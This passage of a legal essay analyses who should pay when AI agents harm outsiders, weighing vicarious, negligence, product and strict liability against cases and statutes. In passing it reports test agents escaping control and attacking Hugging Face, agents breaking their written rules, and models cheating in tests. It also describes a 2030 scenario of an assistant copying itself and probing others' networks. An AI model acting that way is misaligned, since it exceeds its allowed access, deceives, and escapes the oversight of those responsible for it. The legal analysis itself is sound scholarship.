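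The Workday case is still some way from a decision on who discriminated. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed people with age claims to sue together, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). On 10 November Workday asked her to break up the age group and to refuse permission for wider class claims, which it said could cover millions of applicants. The hearing on the age group is set for 9 March 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

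That hearing may affect Workday's incentives more than the agency question does. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. If 15,000 people each had to find that evidence and sue alone, most would probably give up, and Workday would expect to pay for only a small part of any harm it had caused.

### Does California allege fault or vicarious liability?

California's lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face relies heavily on fault. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Its opening allegations concern OpenAI's own conduct. The company allegedly used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, removed safeguards during experiments, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It learned of the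 attack days later, from Hugging Face. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it ran such tests.

If these allegations are true, California can win without vicarious liability. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) highlights the claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. This is foreseeability in the negligence sense, which is narrower than Judge Friendly's sense in *Bushey* because his covered accidents that happen despite reasonable precautions.

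Some of the attorney general's points would still fit the enterprise-risk theory. He calls the incident "OpenAI's attack" and treats talk of rogue AI as a distraction. He argues that outsiders should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If better precautions would have prevented those incidents, they are evidence of carelessness. If not, they suggest that losing control of agents is a characteristic risk of testing these models.

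In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This reply may likewise help OpenAI against an allegation of carelessness, since a problem that careful companies share is harder to blame on one company's conduct. But under the enterprise-risk theory it is close to an admission, because a problem every lab has is typical of running a lab.

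A victory for California would not settle who compensates victims. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up profits from the risky conduct. Hugging Face would need its own claim to recover its losses.

Hacking statutes may not provide a theory of liability for AI agents. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that these laws fit AI agents badly, Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC*. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a person to access a computer intentionally. In March 2026 a federal court applied it to a Perplexity shopping agent that logged in to customers' Amazon accounts at their request. PYMNTS reports that the court temporarily blocked the agent because Amazon had not given permission, even though the customers had. Perplexity has appealed. Perplexity built its agent to log in to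 these accounts, but OpenAI did not ask its agents to attack Hugging Face, so OpenAI's intention would be much harder to establish.

### Laws that take away an excuse

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, stops defendants from relying on an AI system's autonomy as a standalone defence. They can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

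If the pipes had burst in California, AB 316 would have barred the landlord from arguing in his defense that the agent turned off the heating on its own. He could still argue that he chose the agent carefully, limited it and reviewed its logs. If the shopkeeper could sue only in negligence, she would lose, as she would have before AB 316. The law therefore follows neither theory, since it removes one defense without creating a new ground for liability.

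AB 316 could become more important if courts accepted vicarious liability for AI agents. A user who claimed that his agent had gone on a frolic would be making an argument very close to "the AI did it autonomously". A court might hold that AB 316 rules this argument out, which would undermine Yao's proposal to release users from liability for computational frolics. Or it might reason that the victim has to prove the scope of the agent's work, so disputing that scope is not a defence. Yao welcomes the law as a move away from the idea that autonomous action breaks the chain of human responsibility, but does not discuss this difficulty.

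Connecticut has a similar but narrower law. Since 1 October 2026, according to Mills, its SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. An employer cannot blame a screening tool for rejecting older applicants, but the applicants must still prove unlawful discrimination.

### Laws that choose who pays

A draft American bill, the SAFE AI Act, would go further and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to a December 2026 report in Transformer, a publication about AI policy. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, so it may change a great deal or never become law.

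The draft bill would make the developer liable for an act that nobody intended, which is very different from how the purpose test in employment law treats departures. This fits the enterprise-risk theory better than the control theory, because unintended acts are a typical risk of supplying capable models, even carefully supervised ones. But the enterprise here is the developer's, so the bill would not by itself give the deployer a reason to limit what an agent can access.

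Much would also depend on whose intentions count. When the travel company's agent falsely reported bedbugs to get a customer's deposit back, neither company wanted a false review, but the customer might have welcomed it.

Britain's self-driving vehicle laws are the best example of legislation influenced by the control theory. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the company behind the technology responsible for driving offences. According to Interface, the rules allow the car to hand control back, provided the person in the driving seat has enough time or warning.

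The earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 governs civil liability, and under it the insurer pays first and recovers the money later. Control matters less under this Act because an injured pedestrian can claim without knowing who controlled the car. Interface treats both Acts as examples of liability following control, but the 2018 Act is arguably closer to enterprise risk when the victim claims compensation, the stage that matters most to them.

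Interface suggests that prompts could hand responsibility back to the users of AI agents in a similar way. The evidence that people approve coding agents' requests almost automatically counts against this. Unlike a driver who takes the wheel, someone who clicks "approve" for the fiftieth time may control very little. A developer should therefore not be able to shed liability just by adding prompts.

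### Europe considered vicarious liability and chose something else

The clearest official support for vicarious liability came from an expert group that advised the European Commission in 2019. The group recommended that anyone who uses autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be liable for it as they would be for the helper. The landlord would then pay for the heating agent's mistake if he would have had to pay for the same mistake by a caretaker. Courts would judge the technology by the standard expected of human helpers until it outperformed them, and then by the standard of comparable technology. This is a compromise between Huberman's reasonable person standard and the tougher one Diamantis wants for software.

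The recommendation would have copied each country's rules for human helpers, along with any disagreements about them, so its results would have differed between countries. In Germany, an employer can normally avoid liability in tort for a worker by proving that it chose and supervised him carefully. The careful landlord could presumably do the same for his agent. French law gives employers no such defence, so he would have to pay there.

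For more dangerous technology, such as robots in public places, the group proposed strict liability for the operator. It defined the operator as the person who controls the risk and benefits from the operation. This definition combines the two theories, much as Diamantis does. If there were several operators, the one with the most control over the risk would be liable.

The Commission did not adopt this plan. Its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive kept fault as the basis of liability but would have made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

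The EU has passed a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. It makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Because liability depends on whether the product is defective, the directive doesn't address why a principal should be liable for an agent's acts, which remains a question for each country's own law.

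The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is confident that existing law can largely deal with AI harms. Because software is not a legal person, the law would have to do this mainly through rules on contracts, defective products and the fault of people and companies. This approach offers little to the victim of an accident that happened despite everyone's care. The Taskforce's statements do not bind judges, although judges may find them persuasive.

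### "What do we do about the tool?"

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), rejects the idea that an AI agent is an independent actor. He told a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ferguson explained that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody wonders what to do about the tool. The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR.

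The American Law Institute took much the same view in 2006, when it called computer programs instrumentalities of the people who use them. That view works well when a program did what someone told it to do. Ferguson said audit trails had shown that programs had followed instructions in cases where companies claimed to have lost control. But treating an agent as a tool does not determine who should pay when it does something its user forbade. The PocketOS agent, as Brinsa points out, broke its written rules, and the agents behind the Hugging Face attack went beyond their tasks.

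Ferguson's earlier decisions suggest he would look for fault. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC took action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He thought a company supplying a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use it illegally. On the same day he supported action against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about its AI. The FTC set aside the Rytr order in December 2025. Brinsa concludes that Ferguson cares about direction, knowledge, control and conduct, which puts him closer to the control theory than to enterprise risk.

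Zweifel-Keegan thinks Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails amounts to an unofficial federal standard, under which companies need detailed records of who authorised a task and what limits applied. One speech is weak support for that claim, and Brinsa is right that none of it is law yet. Still, a company that expects the FTC to ask for its logs has a reason to keep them, which may offset the temptation to keep few records in case victims use them against it.

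### The burst pipes under each approach

The table applies each approach to the careful landlord, even where the case or law concerned something quite different. Several entries are guesses about how far a court would extend the reasoning.

| Approach | Closest theory | Who would pay the shopkeeper? |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v Air Canada* | Neither: the airline was careless | Nobody, if the landlord proved his care |
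| German ruling on Google | Perhaps enterprise risk | The landlord, but only on the broader reading |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Neither: delegation of a job | Perhaps the developer, if it took over the landlord's job and was itself at fault |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Mainly neither: OpenAI's own fault | Nobody |
| AB 316 | Neither | Nobody |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Enterprise risk, placed on the developer | The developer, if turning off the heating counts as unintended |
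| UK self-driving vehicle Acts | Control for crimes, a mixture for injuries | An insurer, which could then pursue others |
| EU expert group | The existing rule for human helpers | The landlord in France, but perhaps nobody in Germany |
| Ferguson's remarks | Mainly control | Unclear: he discussed tools that follow instructions |

### What no court has decided

The careful landlord's case is still unsettled almost everywhere. To hold him vicariously liable, a judge would have to accept either that an agent's conduct can be a tort without a human wrongdoer, or that the conduct is legally the landlord's own even though he took reasonable care. The judge would then have to decide whether turning off the heating fell within the agent's work. No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI agent can go on a "frolic", the legal term for an employee's departure from work for their own purposes,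 or on how two careful companies should share the loss when both could direct the same agent.

The pending cases may not answer these questions. Mobley's claim depends on discrimination statutes and treats a company as the agent. MacIsaac's claim concerns what Google published. California could win by proving that OpenAI was careless. Even if Hugging Face sued for its own losses, a judge who found OpenAI at fault would not need to consider vicarious liability.

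A better test case would involve a stranger with a substantial loss and a deployer with excellent records of its precautions. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to consider whether an agent's deployer authorised its conduct. If that means specific permission, the landlord wins, because he never told the agent to turn off the heating in a frost. But English judges have not required specific instructions since Chief Justice Holt's time.

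## Would another form of liability serve better?

Courts and legislatures could leave vicarious liability alone and compensate the shopkeeper for her ruined stock another way. In his 2023 essay on vicarious liability for AI, Diamantis sets out criteria that any model of vicarious liability for algorithms should meet. They include good outcomes, a realistic chance of adoption, and programming values such as explainability. Good outcomes include efficient incentives for the people who develop or deploy algorithms, and justice for victims. He concludes that most of the available models fail these few but demanding criteria.

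It seems fair to judge the other forms of liability by the same standard. A good rule would compensate people like the shopkeeper, give somebody a reason to prevent another burst pipe, and require only evidence that claimants can realistically get. Explainability matters mainly for the evidence requirement, because a court can more easily judge an agent's decisions when the agent leaves a clear account of them.

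### Does negligence law already cope?

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks existing tort law is largely adequate. He argues that AI agents resemble traditional products in most ways that matter for liability, and that scholars who want a new liability system exaggerate how different AI is. He sees difficulties with very complex or opaque systems, and with systems whose benefits go largely to outsiders, but he would deal with these by adjusting existing rules.

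Causation is one of the harder problems. Even if the heating agent's developer tested it carelessly, the shopkeeper must show that better testing would have saved her stock, which is difficult if nobody can explain why the agent turned off the heating. Herbosch compares such claims to medical cases in which nobody knows whether proper treatment would have cured the patient. Some courts compensate the patient for the lost chance of recovery. If proper testing would have had a 40 per cent chance of exposing the fault, and the stock was worth $50,000, the shopkeeper would receive $20,000 on that approach. Under the usual rule she would receive nothing, because proper testing would more likely than not have missed the fault.

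Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, also thinks existing doctrines are flexible enough. A court can decide how generally to describe a foreseeable harm, and AI companies know that their systems sometimes pursue the wrong goal. Petrin (2026) is more cautious. He finds corporate liability law broadly adaptable, but strained where it depends on a particular human's fault. English law may place liability further up the supply chain. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce says in its final statement that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does in autonomous mode.

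Developers would then need to know what care the law expects of them. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard with four requirements:

- before a high-risk action, such as one that is irreversible or affects an outsider, the agent describes its plan and asks for confirmation
- when it gives advice that someone might rely on, it shows its sources and how uncertain it is
- during long tasks, it checks from time to time that it is still pursuing the user's goal
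- whoever controls the logging keeps records that reveal any tampering

Yao illustrates the second requirement with *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation if the software presented them as real decisions it had looked up, but the lawyers would be mainly to blame if it labelled them as unverified and included a warning to check them.

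The standard makes carelessness easier to prove. A court can check the code, the interface and the logs for the features without assessing a statistical model. But a feature can exist and do very little, as when most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Yao accepts that users may get used to confirmation requests and wants experiments to test this. Until then, a developer could partly meet the first requirement with a confirmation button that users click without reading the request.

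### Where negligence falls short

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers but finds a serious gap in it. People generally owe strangers no duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. In a well-known New York case, an outside lender relied on an audit report that accountants had prepared carelessly, and recovered nothing. Similarly, if a user tells an agent to keep his online business profitable and the agent defrauds a stranger, the usual rule means the developer owes the stranger nothing, however carelessly it tested the agent. Ramakrishnan suggests that the developer is in the same legal position as a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and chatters about share prices to someone who then invests.

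Vicarious liability could fill this gap by treating the fraud as fraud. Ramakrishnan acknowledges this advantage but would rather widen the duty of care, so that developers must take care not to release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a human did them. He would also let a jury find a developer careless because its model had plainly malfunctioned, without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. The shopkeeper could then get her claim against the developer to a jury by showing that the agent turned off the heating in a hard frost.

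He prefers negligence partly because vicarious liability can lead a court to examine the wrong conduct. In one of his examples, a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the model made the answer up, a court could call it careless. If it took the answer from a bad database that its developer supplied, the model may have behaved reasonably, and then there would be no tort for which the developer could be vicariously liable. This is a good reason to keep negligence, but it is a weak reason to reject vicarious liability, because a defendant can be liable under both. A bakery, for example, can be liable for its driver's carelessness and for its own failure to fix the van's brakes.

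Ramakrishnan's objection to statistical standards, such as the combined accident rate Diamantis proposes, is stronger. If nearly every doctor uses the same diagnostic model, its error rate will match the profession's almost by definition, so comparing it with doctors could never show that it was careless. A general-purpose agent that runs a whole house may have no obvious counterpart. But for a single act, such as turning off the heating, a court can ask what a competent caretaker would have done.

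None of this helps the shopkeeper if the developer and the landlord can both show they took care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to outsiders. It is not an adequate way to compensate them. It can also let a business profit, as the letting agency did, from an agent that does more harm than good. Negligence is therefore best used alongside vicarious liability, for cases where people were careless even though their software behaved reasonably.

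### Suing the developer over a defective product

Under product liability, people harmed by AI agents would mostly sue the developer, often without having to prove carelessness. Diamantis (2020) objected that many important algorithms are not products, so their victims may have no remedy. For example, a bank that writes software to screen its own customers never sells it.

The law has since partly met that objection. The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product. American law is less settled, and Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a lawsuit against Character Technologies over its companion chatbot, but the company agreed to settle in January 2026. A bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers.

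Treating software as a product does not help when a company keeps the software to itself. OpenAI was testing its agents, not selling them, when they attacked Hugging Face. Stolen models and many free releases may also fall outside product liability rules.

Courts would also have to decide what counts as a defect. In some product cases, California jurors weigh a design's risks against its benefits, and consider whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. Ramakrishnan points out that developers do not exactly design a model's behaviour. An automated process of trial and error finds the billions of numbers that determine it. If the heating agent's developer never tested it in freezing weather, the plaintiff would naturally complain about the testing, and asking jurors about alternative designs may confuse them.

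Herbosch would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which a maker is liable no matter how careful it was. Ramakrishnan doubts that serious flaws in these models belong in that category. A typical manufacturing defect is one cracked bottle in a batch of sound ones, whereas every copy of the heating agent has the same weakness. Herbosch's approach would make the shopkeeper's claim much easier, but it would require giving "manufacturing defect" a new meaning.

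Product liability developed to protect customers, which can put bystanders at a disadvantage. In 1998 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim by victims of a fertiliser bomb because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Similarly, a customer who wants his deposit back might be happy with an agent that posts false reviews. Product liability also does not normally cover financial losses, such as the guesthouse's lost bookings. The shopkeeper would have a better claim because her ruined stock is property damage.

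But even she would have to show more than the single careless act that makes a caretaker's employer liable. An agent that makes one error in ten million decisions may have no defect. And if only the developer has to pay, the landlord has little reason to set a minimum temperature. Product liability cannot replace a rule that covers individual mistakes, but it is a useful second claim when the developer could have built something safer, because it makes the developer pay for its part in the harm.

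### Treating agents like explosives

In American law, someone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting, is liable for the physical harm it causes, no matter how careful they were. Broadly, the activity must be uncommon and carry a serious risk that reasonable care cannot remove. If running a heating agent qualified, the shopkeeper would have to prove only that the agent caused the damage, without comparing the agent to a caretaker.

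Huberman replies that many autonomous machines will be safer than the people they replace, which is convincing for routine work. If an agent makes fewer mistakes than a caretaker, treating it like dynamite under the law gives the landlord a reason to keep the caretaker. Huberman's reply is less convincing for work that no human did before, or where the agent does well on average but has a small chance of causing an enormous loss. The legal scholar Renee Henson defends strict liability for catastrophic harm from AI models, and showing that agents cause fewer ordinary accidents does not refute her argument.

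A general rule of strict liability would also cover harm for which it seems wrong to blame the developer. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Developers might withhold useful abilities if they had to pay for every misuse but received only part of the benefit. Insurance would be hard to arrange because a general-purpose model has so many possible misuses. A legislature could avoid most of these problems by limiting strict liability to what agents do without being asked, as the draft SAFE AI Act would.

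Testing hacking agents is probably the best candidate for this kind of liability. Few organisations do it, and several have reported agents breaking out. The traditional rule might still not help Hugging Face, because a break-in to a computer system may cause no physical harm. A statute could cover such losses. For this kind of testing, it could also replace vicarious liability, because the victim would no longer have to show that the agent did anything a court would call a tort. Running a heating system or collecting rent is too ordinary an activity for this kind of liability.

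### Rules for the agents themselves

Negligence, product liability and strict liability all make a person or company pay in the hope of changing what the software does. In *Law-Following AI 4*, Cullen O'Keefe (2022) would rather have AI agents follow the law directly.

He considers an agent that aims to benefit its principal and counts any damages the principal might have to pay. Such an agent has a reason to avoid harming outsiders, but also a reason to avoid getting caught. Suppose Heyneman's agent could gain him $5,000 by telling the Davos organisers a lie about a rival speaker, who could claim $30,000 if she found out. If the agent puts the chance of discovery at 10 per cent, the lie has an expected cost of only $3,000 and is worth telling. An agent built to follow the law would not tell it, because the lie is unlawful even if it is unlikely to be discovered.

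O'Keefe's main argument is that law-following requires only abilities that vicarious liability already requires. To estimate whether its principal will be liable, the agent must first judge whether an act is unlawful. Having it act on that judgement is simpler than adding a second calculation about damages. He adds that vicarious liability alone leaves an AI agent less constrained than a human employee, who is also personally liable.

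This is persuasive about how agents should make decisions, but it does not show that principals' liability is unnecessary. Someone has to build an agent that follows the law reliably, and businesses have to choose it even when a less scrupulous one would earn them more. Some of the models Kouremetis tested cheated whatever their instructions, so buyers cannot yet assume that an agent is reliable. The heating agent also made a mistake rather than weighing the shopkeeper's damages against the fuel bill, and law-following agents will make mistakes too. O'Keefe's proposal does not settle who pays for them, so it should be used alongside vicarious liability.

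Legislators have become interested in the same idea. Statutes in California and New York require large developers to have safety plans for certain serious risks. These include the risk that a model, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

*How to Count AIs* argues that the law will also have to punish and reward agents themselves, because making a principal pay will not always change the behaviour of an agent that works for long periods with little supervision. A capable agent that pursues goals, whether or not it is conscious, should avoid conduct if the penalty would set those goals back. The article therefore proposes the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and defend lawsuits, but its acts would have legal effect only with its digital certificate. Agents need money and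 computing power for almost anything they do, so those running the company would have a reason to keep it out of trouble.

This might suit agents that run a business for years. It suits the heating agent less well, because that agent has no apparent long-term plans that a fine could disrupt. The landlord could also give his A-corp just enough money to run the boiler, leaving the shopkeeper to sue a company with almost no assets. The article suggests that human owners could be responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm, which might free the careful landlord from liability altogether. Unless A-corps had to hold enough assets or insurance to pay their victims, they would be a poor substitute for the owner's vicarious liability, though they might supplement it.

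### Which agent did it?

*How to Count AIs* opens with a story set in 2030. A homeowner lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult another company's AI service. Meanwhile, a group of cheaper agents examines nearby networks. Three months later, FBI agents come to the door because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The cheaper agents no longer exist, the other systems report that they kept within their limits, and nobody can say where the agent that approved the connection came from.

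The contractor would struggle to recover its loss under any of these rules. A negligence claim requires a careless person, a product claim requires a particular defective product, and strict liability still requires someone whose activity caused the harm. The contractor cannot hold a principal vicariously liable without knowing whom the agent was working for. A penalty aimed at the agent will deter nothing if it falls on a different agent.

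The article distinguishes "thin" identification, which connects an act to the human behind it, from "thick" identification, which identifies the agent itself as a lasting unit with stable goals. Thin identification is enough for any rule that makes people pay, and banks do something similar when they check who their customers are. Penalties for agents require thick identification as well, which is much harder because agents can copy themselves, split up and merge. This difference is a considerable advantage for principals' liability under Diamantis's criterion of realistic adoption.

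Lior suggests courts could divide the loss among AI companies by market share when nobody can tell whose AI did the harm. A California court did this for DES, a drug whose victims often could not identify the manufacturer. If three developers had 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the market for heating agents, they would pay $25,000, $15,000 and $10,000 towards the shopkeeper's $50,000 of stock. Lior thinks this would encourage companies to keep track of what they release.

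Courts have been reluctant to apply market-share liability outside the DES cases, partly because it suits interchangeable products. AI agents are not interchangeable. Some cheat far more often than others in Gray Swan's tests, yet two developers with equal market shares would pay the same even if one's agent cheated more. The rule also does not cover deployers such as a landlord who uses a heating agent, because they have no share of the market for selling agents.
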